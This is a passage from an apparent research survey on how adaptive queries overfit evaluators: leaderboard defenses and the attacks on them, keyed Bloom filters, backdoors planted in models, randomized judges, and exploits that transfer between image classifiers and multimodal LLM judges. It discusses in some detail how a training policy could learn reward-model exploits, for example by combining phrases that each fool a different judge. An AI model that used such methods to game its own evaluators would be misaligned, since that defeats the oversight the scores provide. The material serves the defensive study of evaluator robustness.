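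*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a method, Thresholdout, that makes better use of noise by adding it only when necessary. The analyst can see the training set but not the holdout set. When the analyst submits a model, Thresholdout compares its accuracy on the two sets. If the two accuracies differ by less than a slightly noisy threshold, Thresholdout returns the training accuracy, which the analyst already knows. Otherwise, it returns the holdout accuracy plus noise and deducts one from a budget B. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

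Suppose the threshold is three points and a model scores 80% on the training set. If it scores 79% on the holdout set, the analyst sees 80% and learns only that the two scores are close. If it scores 60% on the holdout set, the analyst sees a figure near 60% and uses up one unit of the budget. The boosting attack makes little progress because a random list scores about 50% on both sets, so the attacker nearly always sees a training score.

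Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is accurate to within a chosen tolerance until the analyst has overfitted the training set B times. The number of queries can be exponential in n, as long as B grows more slowly than n². An analyst whose models rarely overfit can therefore use the same holdout set almost indefinitely.

### The Ladder and attacks on it

Blum and Hardt's defense, the Ladder, reports a new score only if that score beats the competitor's previous best by at least a fixed step, and rounds it to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. It doesn't need noise. As with sketch switching, the published answer rarely changes. If the step is five points, the published score can improve only about 20 times, however many submissions the competitor makes.

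The Ladder's record for one competitor can be written as a short list of when the score improved and what it became. For 10,000 submissions and five-point steps, Blum and Hardt's encoding of this list takes about 430 bits, so the competitor can have seen at most about 2^430 different records. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to every submission that could follow from any of these records bounds the error in the best reported score. With the best step size, the bound is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so it hardly grows with the number of submissions, k.

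For 10,000 labels, however, the guarantee with five-point steps still allows an error of about 17 points. The Ladder did better than that in Blum and Hardt's experiment with 4,000 labels, where the boosting attack raised its score no further than one would expect from the highest-scoring of k random lists. When they replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system.

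Zheng showed that the protection weakens if one person has many accounts. With M accounts, the bound on the error rises to order (M log k / n)^(1/3). If that person opens a new account for every submission, the Ladder works no better than an ordinary leaderboard, because it always reports an account's first score. Blum and Hardt had suggested a stricter version that doesn't assume everyone has a single account. It runs one Ladder for each place in the ranking instead of one for each team.

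Reporting only exact ranks isn't safe either. Zheng's attacker uses two accounts, changes one answer at a time, and watches whether one account overtakes the other. An overtake means the change was correct, and the attacker eventually reaches a perfect score.

Blum and Hardt also proposed a version that sets the step automatically, requiring a larger improvement the more answers a submission changes from the previous best. Zheng's attack on this version changes two answers at a time. If both changes are correct, the score rises by 2/n, but the required improvement is only about 1.4/n, so the leaderboard reports every such success.

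A competitor who already knows some labels can get more information from the ordinary Ladder. Hardt describes an attack in which the competitor deliberately gets easy questions wrong at first and corrects a few more in each submission. Each submission beats the last by enough to get a new score, which also shows how well the random guesses on the hard questions did. Hardt proves that no leaderboard whose new scores stay close to the actual test scores can guarantee an error below order n^(−1/3). His Shaky Ladder adds noise and improves the guarantee to about n^(−0.4). Ignoring constants and logarithms, these errors are 4.6 and 2.5 percentage points when n is 10,000 labels.

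Small test sets are much easier to overfit. *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) simulated a competition with 120 cases, about 40 of them on the leaderboard, and 1,000 features unrelated to the outcome. The attacker submits one model for each feature and keeps the last feature that made the Ladder report an improvement. The attacker then tries adding each remaining feature to it, and repeats the process. After ten rounds, or about 10,000 submissions, the reported error was around 0.4, while the expected error on new data was about 1, no better than always guessing the average. The attack assumes unlimited submissions. To counter it, the paper averages the score over random resamples of the leaderboard data, which makes small improvements harder to detect.

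### A limit of about n² queries

Noise stops helping at around n² queries, where n is the number of random samples the evaluator holds from a population. Steinke and Ullman (2015) proved in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* that no efficient method can do substantially better in general. In their setup, an adversary asks for the population average of some quantity between −1 and 1, sees the answer, and then chooses the next query.

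The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. It also requires the number of possible examples to grow faster than any power of n, because otherwise the samples could represent the whole population well. Under these conditions, for every β below 1/2 there is a number of queries, of order n²/(1/2 − β)⁴, for which no efficient evaluator can keep at least a share 1 − β of its answers within 0.99 of the truth, with probability at least one half, against every adversary. This is a very low standard, since an evaluator that always answers 0 is never off by more than 1.

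The proof uses an idea from the fight against film piracy. A studio sells a film to many customers and hides a different pattern of marks in each copy. To disguise where their pirated film came from, n pirates mix their copies scene by scene. But wherever all their copies have the same mark, the pirated film has it too. A fingerprinting code is a set of patterns that lets the studio trace at least one of the pirates. If the studio is selling a TV series, it can cut off each pirate it identifies before the next episode, until it has caught them all.

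In the proof, the adversary acts as the studio, the members of the population are the customers, and the n samples are the pirates. Each query marks every member of the population with +1 or −1. The evaluator has access only to its own samples' marks, so its answers tend to match them. For each member, the adversary keeps a running total of how well the answers have matched that member's marks. After ℓ queries, the samples' totals average about ℓ/n, while everyone else's vary randomly by about √ℓ. The adversary can identify the samples once ℓ/n exceeds √ℓ, which happens at around n² queries. It drops each member it identifies from later queries, until the evaluator has access to no marks and its answers are only guesses.

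The evaluator could defeat this attack if it could read everyone's marks in the query and average them. Steinke and Ullman therefore give every member of the population a secret key and encrypt each mark with that member's key. The evaluator has only its own samples' keys, and an efficient evaluator can't break the encryption. If each example contains on the order of n² bits, the keys can be long enough to resist unlimited computing power, and the n² limit holds without any assumption about one-way functions.

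With shorter examples, an evaluator with unlimited computing power can answer exponentially many queries. *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (Lyu and Talwar, 2024) shows that the number of samples needed to answer k queries with error at most α, when there are N possible examples, is on the order of √(log N) · log k / α³, up to a factor of log(1/α). The lower bound applies to evaluators whose answers are accurate for both the samples and the population. If the answers only have to be accurate for the population, the best known lower bound is smaller by a factor of 1/α.

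The adversary in Steinke and Ullman's proof knows the whole population, including the keys, so the theorem doesn't imply that an ordinary competitor could use up a test set in n² submissions. It also doesn't contradict the guarantees for Thresholdout and the Ladder, which give no new answer to most queries.

### A budget of bits

The counting argument behind the Ladder's guarantee also shows how quickly other kinds of answers use up a secret. As Dwork and colleagues point out, answers that fit into b bits can lead to at most 2^b different final submissions, so the bound for fixed submissions applies with k = 2^b. The error is then at most about

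$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2}{2n}}\approx 0.59\sqrt{\frac{b}{n}}.$$

The boosting attack uses one bit from each score, whether it was above one half, and gains about 0.32√(k/n) while k is small. That is more than half of the largest gain this bound allows from k one-bit answers.

For 10,000 questions and a tolerance of five points, the budget is about 70 bits. A single exact score can carry up to 13 bits, so six of them could exceed it. But answers that are nearly always the same carry much less information. If a competitor gets 10,000 yes-or-no answers and at most five of them are "no", the whole record takes only about 60 bits, because it just has to specify which answers were "no". The final submission's score then has about a one in 3,000 chance of being off by more than five points. Dwork and colleagues use this in a second method, which limits the number of failed checks and allows many more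 successful ones.

The budget grows in proportion to the number of questions. If each of the 76,800 rewards in Lyu, Zhao and Qin's small training run revealed one bit, a test set would need more than ten million questions for this argument to guarantee an error below five points. New questions provide a new budget, and *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends judging contestants only on examples that have never contributed to a reported score.

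These calculations cover only errors that come from the particular questions in the test set. If a grading model gives long answers higher scores, an optimizer may have this information before its first query and exploit it without using any of the budget. New questions wouldn't help if the same model graded them.

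## Mathematical results: secret keys and random evaluators

Cryptography can protect an evaluator far better than the methods used for test sets and sketches. The best-studied example is the Bloom filter, a compact test of whether an item belongs to a set.

Suppose a mail provider has a list of a million approved senders, which takes 20 megabytes at 20 bytes per address. A Bloom filter replaces the list with a long row of bits, all initially zero, and several hash functions, each of which maps an address to a position in the row. To add an address, the provider sets the bits at its positions to one. To check a sender, the provider computes the sender's positions and accepts the sender if all the bits there are one. The filter never rejects an approved sender, but it accepts some unapproved ones because other addresses have set all the bits at their positions. These false positives are the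 filter's exploits. For a false-positive rate of 1%, a filter for a million addresses needs at least 6.6 million bits, or about 0.8 megabytes.

The 1% figure holds if strangers choose their addresses without regard to the hash functions. A spammer who knows the hash functions and the bits can compute as many false positives as they like. A spammer who knows neither can still open email accounts, send test messages to their own mailbox and see which ones arrive. In *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, Naor and Yogev (2014) studied how much the second spammer can learn.

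### A filter with a secret key

Naor and Yogev define security through a game. The adversary chooses the set and makes queries that can depend on earlier answers. It then names an item outside the set that it hasn't queried, and wins if the filter accepts it. A filter is strongly resilient if no efficient adversary can win noticeably more often than the ordinary false-positive rate, after any polynomial number of queries.

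Naor and Yogev's construction adds one step to an existing filter. The provider picks a random key and uses it to scramble every address when building the filter and when checking a sender. The scrambling function is a pseudorandom permutation. It gives every input a different output, and no efficient adversary without the key can distinguish it from a truly random reshuffling. Their implementation uses AES, the standard encryption cipher. A 128-bit key adds very little to the filter's 6.6 million bits.

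If the reshuffling were truly random, any new address the adversary named would land in a random place that no earlier query had touched, so the filter would accept it with a probability of about 1%, whatever the adversary had learned. An adversary that did noticeably better against the real filter would have shown that the scrambling wasn't random, and so would have broken the cipher. The earlier answers show the adversary which of the addresses it queried are false positives, but don't help it find others. By contrast, each score from the essay grader that adds up weighted features gives information about weights that apply to every essay.

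Only the key has to stay secret. The provider could publish the algorithm and all 6.6 million bits.

But the guarantee covers only new false positives. A spammer who tries random addresses still finds that about one in a hundred works, and can keep using it until the provider blocks it. Naor and Yogev consider this tolerable for email because each query uses up one of the spammer's accounts and abused addresses are easy to block. In training, one repeatable exploit is enough, so a keyed evaluator with a 1% false-positive rate might give protection for only a few hundred queries. To last through a training run, the evaluator would also need a tiny false-positive rate or a way to block exploits after their first use.

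*Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* (Tirmazi, 2025) discusses a stricter test by Naor and Oved in which the adversary may decline to name an item. If the false-positive rate is ε, the adversary gains 1/ε for naming a false positive and loses 1/(1 − ε) for a wrong guess, so blind guessing breaks even on average. A filter with a small chance of entering a state where it accepts everything can pass the original test, but it fails the stricter one because the adversary can notice that state and name an item only then. Tirmazi proves that the standard Bloom filter with keyed hash functions fails the stricter test in all practical cases, although another keyed design passes it.

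The key protects the filter because breaking it is computationally hard, even though the filter's answers contain enough information to do so. Naor and Yogev show that if a filter uses m bits of memory and has the lowest false-positive rate ε that this memory allows, then on the order of m/ε answers about random addresses are enough. In our example this is about 660 million, ignoring constants. Any setting of the memory that fits all those answers will very probably also predict the filter's other verdicts well. An adversary with unlimited computing power could find such a setting and use it to compute new false positives.

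An efficient adversary can't do this if one-way functions exist. Naor and Yogev prove that if one-way functions don't exist, an efficient adversary can break any Bloom filter that saves a meaningful amount of memory, even one that randomizes its answers or changes its memory after each query. They also present a filter that withstands t queries from an adversary with unlimited computing power, but the filter's memory has to grow in proportion to t.

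### Whether a learned evaluator can have such errors

Scrambling works because it gives similar addresses unrelated results. Learned evaluators usually treat similar candidates alike, which an adversary can exploit even when part of the evaluator has a key. *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, 2024) considers filters in which a trained model scores each item first. If the score is high enough, the filter accepts the item immediately. Otherwise, a small ordinary Bloom filter decides. An adversary can look for more false positives by making small changes to a known one, or by giving a new item features that raise its score. Adding a key to the backup filter doesn't help, because items that the model wrongly accepts never reach it.

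The solution is to have the model only choose which of two keyed filters will check the item, so it cannot accept anything by itself.

A model that grades essays or code can't use this solution, because nobody can list all the good answers in advance. The model has to generalize from answers it has seen to answers it hasn't, and its mistakes are likely to generalize too.

A theorem from October 2026 gives a more formal reason to doubt that learned evaluators have key-like errors. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a model misbehave on certain inputs. An attacker can install such a rule by labelling some of the training examples according to it. Kaneko points out that if training on m labelled examples makes a model follow the rule, anyone else with m such examples can learn the rule by running the same training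 procedure. An attacker therefore can't install a rule this way if it is too hard for any efficient method to learn.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. The attacker's success at installing the rule and the defender's success at reconstructing it rose together when the key was a single secret position, but both stayed at chance when the key made the rule cryptographically hard to learn.

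The theorem also covers rules that reward models learn from preference data. If human raters favour confident answers, for example, the reward model learns that bias from the labels, and an optimizer with about as many labelled examples should be able to learn it too. The optimizer can get such examples by querying the reward model. But the theorem assumes a representative sample, which may be hard to collect if the reward model misjudges few of the optimizer's answers. The theorem also leaves out errors that come from the random numbers used in training. So it shows that biases in the labels don't behave like secret keys, but it doesn't rule out other errors that are hard to find.

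### Planted errors that reading doesn't expose

An evaluator's errors can be hard to find even for someone who can read all of its code. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for errors planted deliberately. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company wants a way to get any application approved by changing a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

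One of their methods uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures, and nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the secret key. The company adds a signature check to the model. The check treats part of each application as a message and the unimportant details as its signature, and if the signature is valid, the model changes its decision. The bank can read the entire program, including the check, and still has no efficient way to find any application on which the altered model differs from the original. Seeing applications that the company has already signed doesn't help anyone produce a new one.

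A keyed Bloom filter uses its secret key every time it checks an address, so anyone who reads the whole program, including the key, can compute false positives. The loan model contains only the public key, so publishing its code doesn't reveal any exploits. Gradients shouldn't help either, because an almost valid signature fails the check just as a random one does.

Goldwasser and colleagues' other main method hides even the existence of the backdoor. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained model, even with all the weights and training data. The proof applies to simple networks with one hidden layer of random features. Unlike the signature check, this backdoor can be used by others once they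 see it in action. The company activates it by adding the same secret vector to any input, so someone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to find the vector and then exploit the model at will.

So an optimizer or auditor with white-box access may still be unable to find an evaluator's errors. But these planted errors require a designer with a key, while Goldwasser and colleagues note that anyone can potentially exploit errors that arise naturally. Planted errors are mainly a problem for auditors, since an ordinary optimizer without the key is very unlikely to find one by chance.

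### Drawing a new evaluator for every candidate

Instead of keeping one secret key, an evaluator can draw a new rule for every candidate, for example by picking one of several judges.

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui et al., 2020) analyses this as a game between a defender who chooses a classifier and an attacker who can alter each input slightly. It assumes the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering inputs. If neither side randomizes, the game has no equilibrium, because at least one side could always do better by switching. The paper also proves that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a lower worst-case risk. The mixture usually picks the original classifier and sometimes picks the best response to the optimal attack on the original. An attack designed for one of these two classifiers tends to fail on the other.

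*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which candidates lie on a line. Half of them are bad and sit at 0, and the good ones are split evenly between the points −1 and +1. The attacker can move each candidate by up to 1 and tries to cause as many wrong verdicts as possible. The defender has two classifiers, one that accepts everything to the left of −½ and one that accepts everything to the right of +½.

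If the defender always uses the same classifier, the attacker can make every verdict wrong by moving good candidates to 0 and bad ones to the side the classifier accepts. If the defender flips a coin to choose the classifier for each candidate, the attacker has to move each bad candidate left or right without knowing which side will work, and it gets through half the time. The error rate falls from 100% to 75%.

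The attacker should randomize too. If it always moved bad candidates to the right, the defender could use only the left-hand classifier and reduce the error rate to 50%. When both sides flip coins, neither can do better by changing its strategy.

Meunier and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, games of this kind have at least an approximate equilibrium when both sides can randomize. The defender can therefore publish its classifiers and their probabilities without losing anything, as long as the attacker can't predict each draw. Hiding the probabilities doesn't help against an optimal attacker, because the optimal attack does equally well without them. But to find that attack, the attacker has to know the data and the available classifiers, and may have to solve a very difficult optimization problem.

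In Pinot and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a mixture of two classifiers was 55% accurate under attack, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained to resist attacks. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers didn't prove that their mixture would stay this accurate under stronger attacks, and they warned that better attacks always exist.

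*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves, without assuming a particular attack, that choosing a classifier at random from a group never gives a higher worst-case error than using the group's worst classifier. The attacker has to use one altered input against all the classifiers, so it can't do better than it would with a separate attack on each. This guarantee doesn't hold when the classifiers' scores are averaged into one fixed verdict, and the paper constructs two classifiers whose average is easier to attack than either alone.

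### Retries

The game-theoretic results measure how often an attack succeeds on average, but many attackers need only one success. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, argue that fresh randomness helps such attackers. If a randomized evaluator correctly rejects a candidate with probability p, the probability that it does so N times in a row is pᴺ. Suppose a bad candidate has a 5% chance of acceptance. After 50 tries, the probability of at least one success is

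$$1-0.95^{50}\approx 0.92.$$

The attacker needs no skill for this, since it submits the same candidate every time. A deterministic evaluator would keep giving the same verdict.

In Meunier and colleagues' example, a bad candidate that keeps moving to the right has a 97% chance of getting through within five tries. It would get through on the first try against a fixed classifier that the attacker knew, so the coin flip adds only one submission on average. If a defender chose at random among K judges with entirely different errors, an exploit that fooled only one would need K tries on average, so the delay grows only in proportion to K.

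Lucas and colleagues tested how retries affect randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. As the number of tries increased, the randomized version became less accurate than a version that used the same noise every time, even with 100 noisy copies per label.

They also asked how much fresh randomness helps a defense when the attacker has white-box access. For two of the three defenses they studied, fixing the noise made little difference. The third, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns, and 67% with a single pattern. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes separating the robustness that remains when the attacker and the evaluator use the same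 noise from the robustness that exists because randomness makes attacks harder to find. By that measure, about 21 of DiffPure's 88 points come from attacks being harder to find.

An evaluator could store its verdicts and repeat them for identical candidates, but the attacker can often get a new random verdict by changing an irrelevant detail. A penalty for failed attempts may work better. Such penalties are one reason unpredictable inspections can deter people. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a penalty above one nineteenth of the prize makes attempts unprofitable on average.

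Fresh draws can also fail when their results accumulate. Suppose a program keeps a random sample of incoming numbers to estimate their median, and an adversary sees whether the program keeps each one. Woodruff and Zhou describe an attack in which the adversary makes each new number larger than every number the program has kept and smaller than every number it has discarded. The sample then consists entirely of the smallest numbers, although each draw was new and fair.

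### What a policy learns from random scores

A policy in training also gets many tries, but a single lucky success has little effect on it. Let E_r(x) be the score that answer x receives when the evaluator draws rule r, and let Ē(x) be the average of that score over all possible draws. If the draw doesn't depend on the answer, the basic rule for updating the policy gives

$$\text{average over } x \text{ and } r \text{ of } E_r(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)=\text{average over } x \text{ of } \bar E(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x).$$

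So the policy learns to maximize the average score, and the randomness only adds noise to its updates. This is only approximately true for methods such as GRPO, which rescale the scores within each group. White-box attackers of randomized classifiers often optimize the average deliberately, by averaging gradients over many random draws.

If the evaluator picks one of ten judges at random for each answer, an exploit that nine of the judges accept keeps 90% of its reward on average, while one that a single judge accepts keeps 10%. Random selection therefore removes most of the reward for errors peculiar to one judge, but little of the reward for errors that most judges share. The same averaging applies when developers drop rubric criteria at random.

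An exploit is still worth learning if it earns more than the policy's honest answers would. If honest answers average 0.6, the exploit that fools nine judges earns more than that, but the one that fools a single judge does not. On a hard task where honest answers average only 0.02, even the exploit that fools one judge earns five times as much as they do. A policy might also combine exploits. If ten phrases each fool a different judge, an answer that contains all ten could earn the full reward.

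The noise is unlikely to hide these differences for long. If an exploit made up 1% of the answers in a training run with 76,800 rewards, the policy would receive 768 scores for it, enough to estimate an acceptance rate of 10% or 90% to within about one percentage point.

Averaging the scores of all ten judges would give the policy the same expected reward with less noise, but it would require ten times as many evaluations. A majority vote would instead give no reward to the exploit that fools one judge and full reward to the one that fools nine. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows that a defender can often replace a randomized classifier with a majority vote over enough copies of it, with each copy's random numbers drawn in advance. The resulting classifier is deterministic, and its error under attack is closely related to that of the original.

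The value of a vote depends on how independent the judges' errors are. If each of ten judges wrongly accepts 5% of bad candidates, and their errors are independent, only about three in a million bad candidates will fool six or more of them. If all ten make the same errors, the vote will still accept 5% of bad candidates.

Randomized smoothing averages over noisy versions of the candidate rather than over judges. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that if one verdict leads by a large enough margin under the noise, no alteration below a certain size can change the smoothed verdict. This guarantee doesn't require secrecy. Goldwasser and colleagues use smoothing to neutralize planted backdoors, but this works only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor. A designer who knows the noise level can build a backdoor that is activated by a larger change.

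Smoothing works best on small, isolated pockets of error. According to *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026), though, smoothing enough to remove them adds a lot of new error in classifiers more complex than linear ones. Smoothing also can't correct a broad bias. If a judge overrates long answers, it will overrate slightly altered versions of a long answer too, because they are still long.

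## Attack experiments on image classifiers, judges and Go programs

The theorems give no useful query counts for large neural networks, but experiments can measure how often an attacker succeeds with gradients, with queries, or with only a surrogate. In the experiments below, researchers deliberately attack an evaluator that doesn't change during the attack.

### Different levels of access to the same classifiers

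Much of this research uses image classifiers, which assign a picture a label such as "truck". The attacker alters the picture so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and succeeds if the classifier gets the label wrong. Each experiment limits the size of the alteration. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 4/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 4.

An attacker with access to gradients can almost always fool an undefended classifier. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared many attacks on the same 1,000 pictures, limiting the change to each pixel to 16/255. A simple attack that takes ten steps along the gradient made ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, mislabel 99.6% of the pictures.

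Attackers who see only scores need many more steps, though far fewer than the worst case in the theorems. Early methods estimated the gradient from finite differences. In 2018 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues needed roughly ten thousand queries per picture to make an undefended classifier return a label of their choice. The Square Attack, from 2019, repeatedly changes a randomly placed square of the picture and keeps the changes that help, without estimating a gradient. It can often cause an error on an undefended classifier within a few hundred queries.

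Adversarial training makes a classifier much harder to attack. Developers attack the classifier during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered pictures. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested several levels of access on classifiers trained this way, with a limit of 4/255. The table gives the share of pictures whose label the attacker changed, for a defended ResNet-50 and for Swin-L, a larger model that was among the most robust available.

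| What the attacker uses | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 44% | 26% |
| Scores (Square Attack) | 16% | 9% |
| Labels only | 4% | 2% |
| An undefended surrogate, no queries (best result) | 3% | 1% |

On the defended ResNet-50, the gradient attack found an exploit within the limit for 44% of the pictures, so at least that share have one. The attacker who saw scores found about a third as many exploits, and the attacker who saw only labels found about a tenth as many. On a ResNet-50 without adversarial training, hiding the weights achieved very little, because the best transfer attack succeeded on 90% of pictures without any queries. Hiding the weights helped most where the classifier was already hard to attack.

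These figures also depend on how many queries the attacker may make. In a test that allowed larger alterations, Djilani and colleagues doubled the queries for two attacks that combine queries with surrogates. Against the defended ResNet-50, one attack's success rate stayed at about 14% and the other's rose from 33% to 38%. But doubling is a small increase for an optimizer that could make millions of queries, so it is unclear whether these methods can't find the other exploits or would just take much longer to find them.

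### Defenses that only spoil the gradient

If an attacker can read the weights, a designer may still try to make the gradient useless. Nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, were claimed to resist attackers with full access, but had no formal proof. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that the classifiers still made errors on slightly altered pictures, but following the gradient no longer led to those errors. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

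One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, filled up to a certain mark like the column in a thermometer. A tiny change in colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attackers ran the real classifier forwards but computed the gradient with a smooth approximation in place of the encoding step. Each gradient was slightly wrong, but the errors mattered little over many steps. The defense's designers had measured 50% accuracy under attack, and the new attack reduced it to zero. With adversarial training added, the designers had measured 80%, which the new attack reduced to 30%. That is worse than adversarial training achieves by itself, probably because the classifier had trained only against the weaker attack.

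Another defense resized and padded every picture at random, so a gradient computed for one random draw of size and padding was misleading for the next. Its designers measured 33% accuracy under their strongest attack and considered an attack on a much larger set of draws computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over the draws and reduced accuracy to zero. They counted an attack as successful only if the altered picture fooled the classifier ten times out of ten, so another draw would rarely have produced a correct classification.

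PixelDefend cleans up each picture with an image-generating model before classifying it. The chain of calculations is so long that the gradient tends to vanish or explode when it is propagated back. The attackers used an approximate gradient instead and cut PixelDefend's accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

The two defenses that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, and the attackers could not disprove the claims made about them. A classifier trained with one of them still labelled 47% of pictures correctly under attack.

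A spoiled gradient leaves signs that an evaluator's designer can check for. An attacker with full access can do everything that an attacker with less access can, so it should never do worse. If a transfer attack or a random search beats the gradient attack, the gradient is probably misleading. This happened in the original paper on thermometer encoding, where an adversarially trained classifier was 80% accurate under the gradient attack but only 67% accurate on pictures altered to fool a different model. Other signs are that one large step works better than many small ones, or that allowing larger alterations doesn't make the attack more successful.

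*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, June 2026) reports the same pattern in image classifiers trained by rewarding them for correct labels instead of using the standard method. Under a basic gradient attack, one of these classifiers was 56% accurate, compared with 5% for a classifier of the same design with standard training. Successive steps of the attack pointed in similar directions on the standard classifier, but on the one trained by reinforcement learning they were smaller and often pointed in unrelated or opposite directions.

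But altered pictures made with the standard classifier's gradients reduced the new classifier's accuracy to 8%. Under a gradient attack that adapts its steps, the new classifier scored 17% and the standard one 15%, and under the Square Attack both scored about 12%. The limits on the alterations apparently varied between tests, so the useful comparison is between the two classifiers under the same attack. Zou and colleagues conclude that their training method mainly disrupts the search for errors and leaves the errors in place. When they combined it with adversarial training, accuracy under the adaptive attack was 36%, compared with 25% for adversarial training alone, with a similar advantage under the Square Attack. That improvement is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the attacker following a bad gradient.

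Spoiling an evaluator's gradient protects it only from attackers who need that particular gradient. An attacker with the code can often approximate the gradient, and one without the code can try another model's gradient instead. Athalye and colleagues also don't count extra computation as protection. They regard two classifiers as equally robust even if one takes a second to attack and the other takes ten. This makes sense when the attacker can compute in private for as long as it likes, but seems too strict when the attacker pays for each query or the defender can block the attacker.

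### Why separately trained models share errors

Two classifiers trained on the same pictures are exposed to the same regularities. Some are features that people also use, such as the shape of an ear. Others are faint pixel patterns that correlate with a label but that people don't notice. Training picks up both kinds because both help predict the label. An attacker who adds the faint pattern of a different label to a picture may then fool every model that relies on that pattern, including models the attacker has never queried.

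This is one of about ten theories of transfer that Djilani and colleagues discuss. Others hold that models trained on the same task draw similar boundaries between labels, or that their gradients point in similar directions. The theories overlap, and researchers tested most of them on undefended models or with large alterations, so it is hard to tell how much each one explains.

Models with different architectures seem to share fewer errors. In Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, the ten-step attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of pictures. The altered pictures fooled VGG-16, which is also a convolutional network, 36.5% of the time, but fooled ViT, which uses the transformer design common in language models, only 7.5% of the time.

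An attacker can also fit a surrogate too closely. An attack that took a single large step fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on only 49% of pictures, but the same altered pictures fooled the target, VGG-16, 55% of the time. The ten-step attack did better on the surrogate and worse on the target, much as a competitor who overfits a leaderboard does worse on new data. Attacks that smooth out the surrogate's peculiarities transfer better. One method, which corrects each step using the average gradient at nearby points, raised the success rate on ViT from 14.5% to 31.9%. The best attack in its category reached 85% on VGG-16 and 46% on ViT, although it did slightly worse than the ten-step attack on ResNet-50 itself.

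Even these low rates may be enough for an attacker who needs only one success. At a 7.5% success rate, the attacker needs about 13 pictures on average. At 3%, the highest success rate of any transfer attack against the defended ResNet-50, the attacker needs about 34.

The success of an attack depends on how the surrogate was trained as well as on its architecture. When Djilani and colleagues attacked the robust Swin-L with images altered using an ordinary surrogate, they succeeded 0.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% when the surrogate was adversarially trained. Against an undefended ResNet-50, the ordinary surrogate did better, with a success rate of 49% compared with 18% for the adversarially trained one. A plausible explanation is that adversarial training removes many of the errors that ordinary models share, so an attacker has to look for the errors that remain. The gradients of adversarially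 trained models did resemble each other more than they resembled those of ordinary models, even when the architectures differed.

One defended classifier mixed the outputs of a robust model and an ordinary one. It ranked second against gradient attacks but often did worse against transfer attacks than much lower-ranked models, probably because the attackers' surrogate models resembled the ordinary model. An evaluator can therefore look strong when tested against attackers with full access and still be unusually easy to attack without access.

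Some experiments may overstate how well attacks transfer to an unknown target. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) argues that a popular way of testing transfer violates its own black-box assumptions, and proposes tests that give the attacker no prior knowledge. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, for example, the surrogate had the same architecture and training data as the target, which a real attacker may not be able to arrange. But many developers build their judges from the same few public language models, so an attacker may already have a model similar to the hidden judge.

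### From one judge to another

Language models used as judges share some biases. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that they rate text they find easy to predict more highly than human raters do, and that they favour answers from models related to them. An answer that exploits such a bias in one judge could well exploit it in others. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, does not appear to cause the bias towards predictable text. In the paper's own experiments, it made models' writing more predictable but barely changed their preferences as judges of creativity.

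Wang, Pang and colleagues (June 2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, tested how far exploits carry over between judges that score an image from 0 to 100, either for how well it matches a description or for how safe it is. The researchers used the gradients of a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to find slight alterations to images that raised its scores. They then gave the altered images to other judges with the same three scoring prompts. Scores rose by 11 to 13 points on the 7B model, by 4 to 6 points on a 32B model from the same family, and by 0.0 to 0.7 points on GPT-5, a closed model from OpenAI.

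The GPT-5 result doesn't support the claim by Wang, Pang and colleagues that the transfer to closed models is robust. Random noise raised the 32B model's scores by 0.2 to 0.8 points on the same three prompts, so a gain of less than one point may not reflect a shared error. An older attack lowered GPT-5's scores on two of the prompts.

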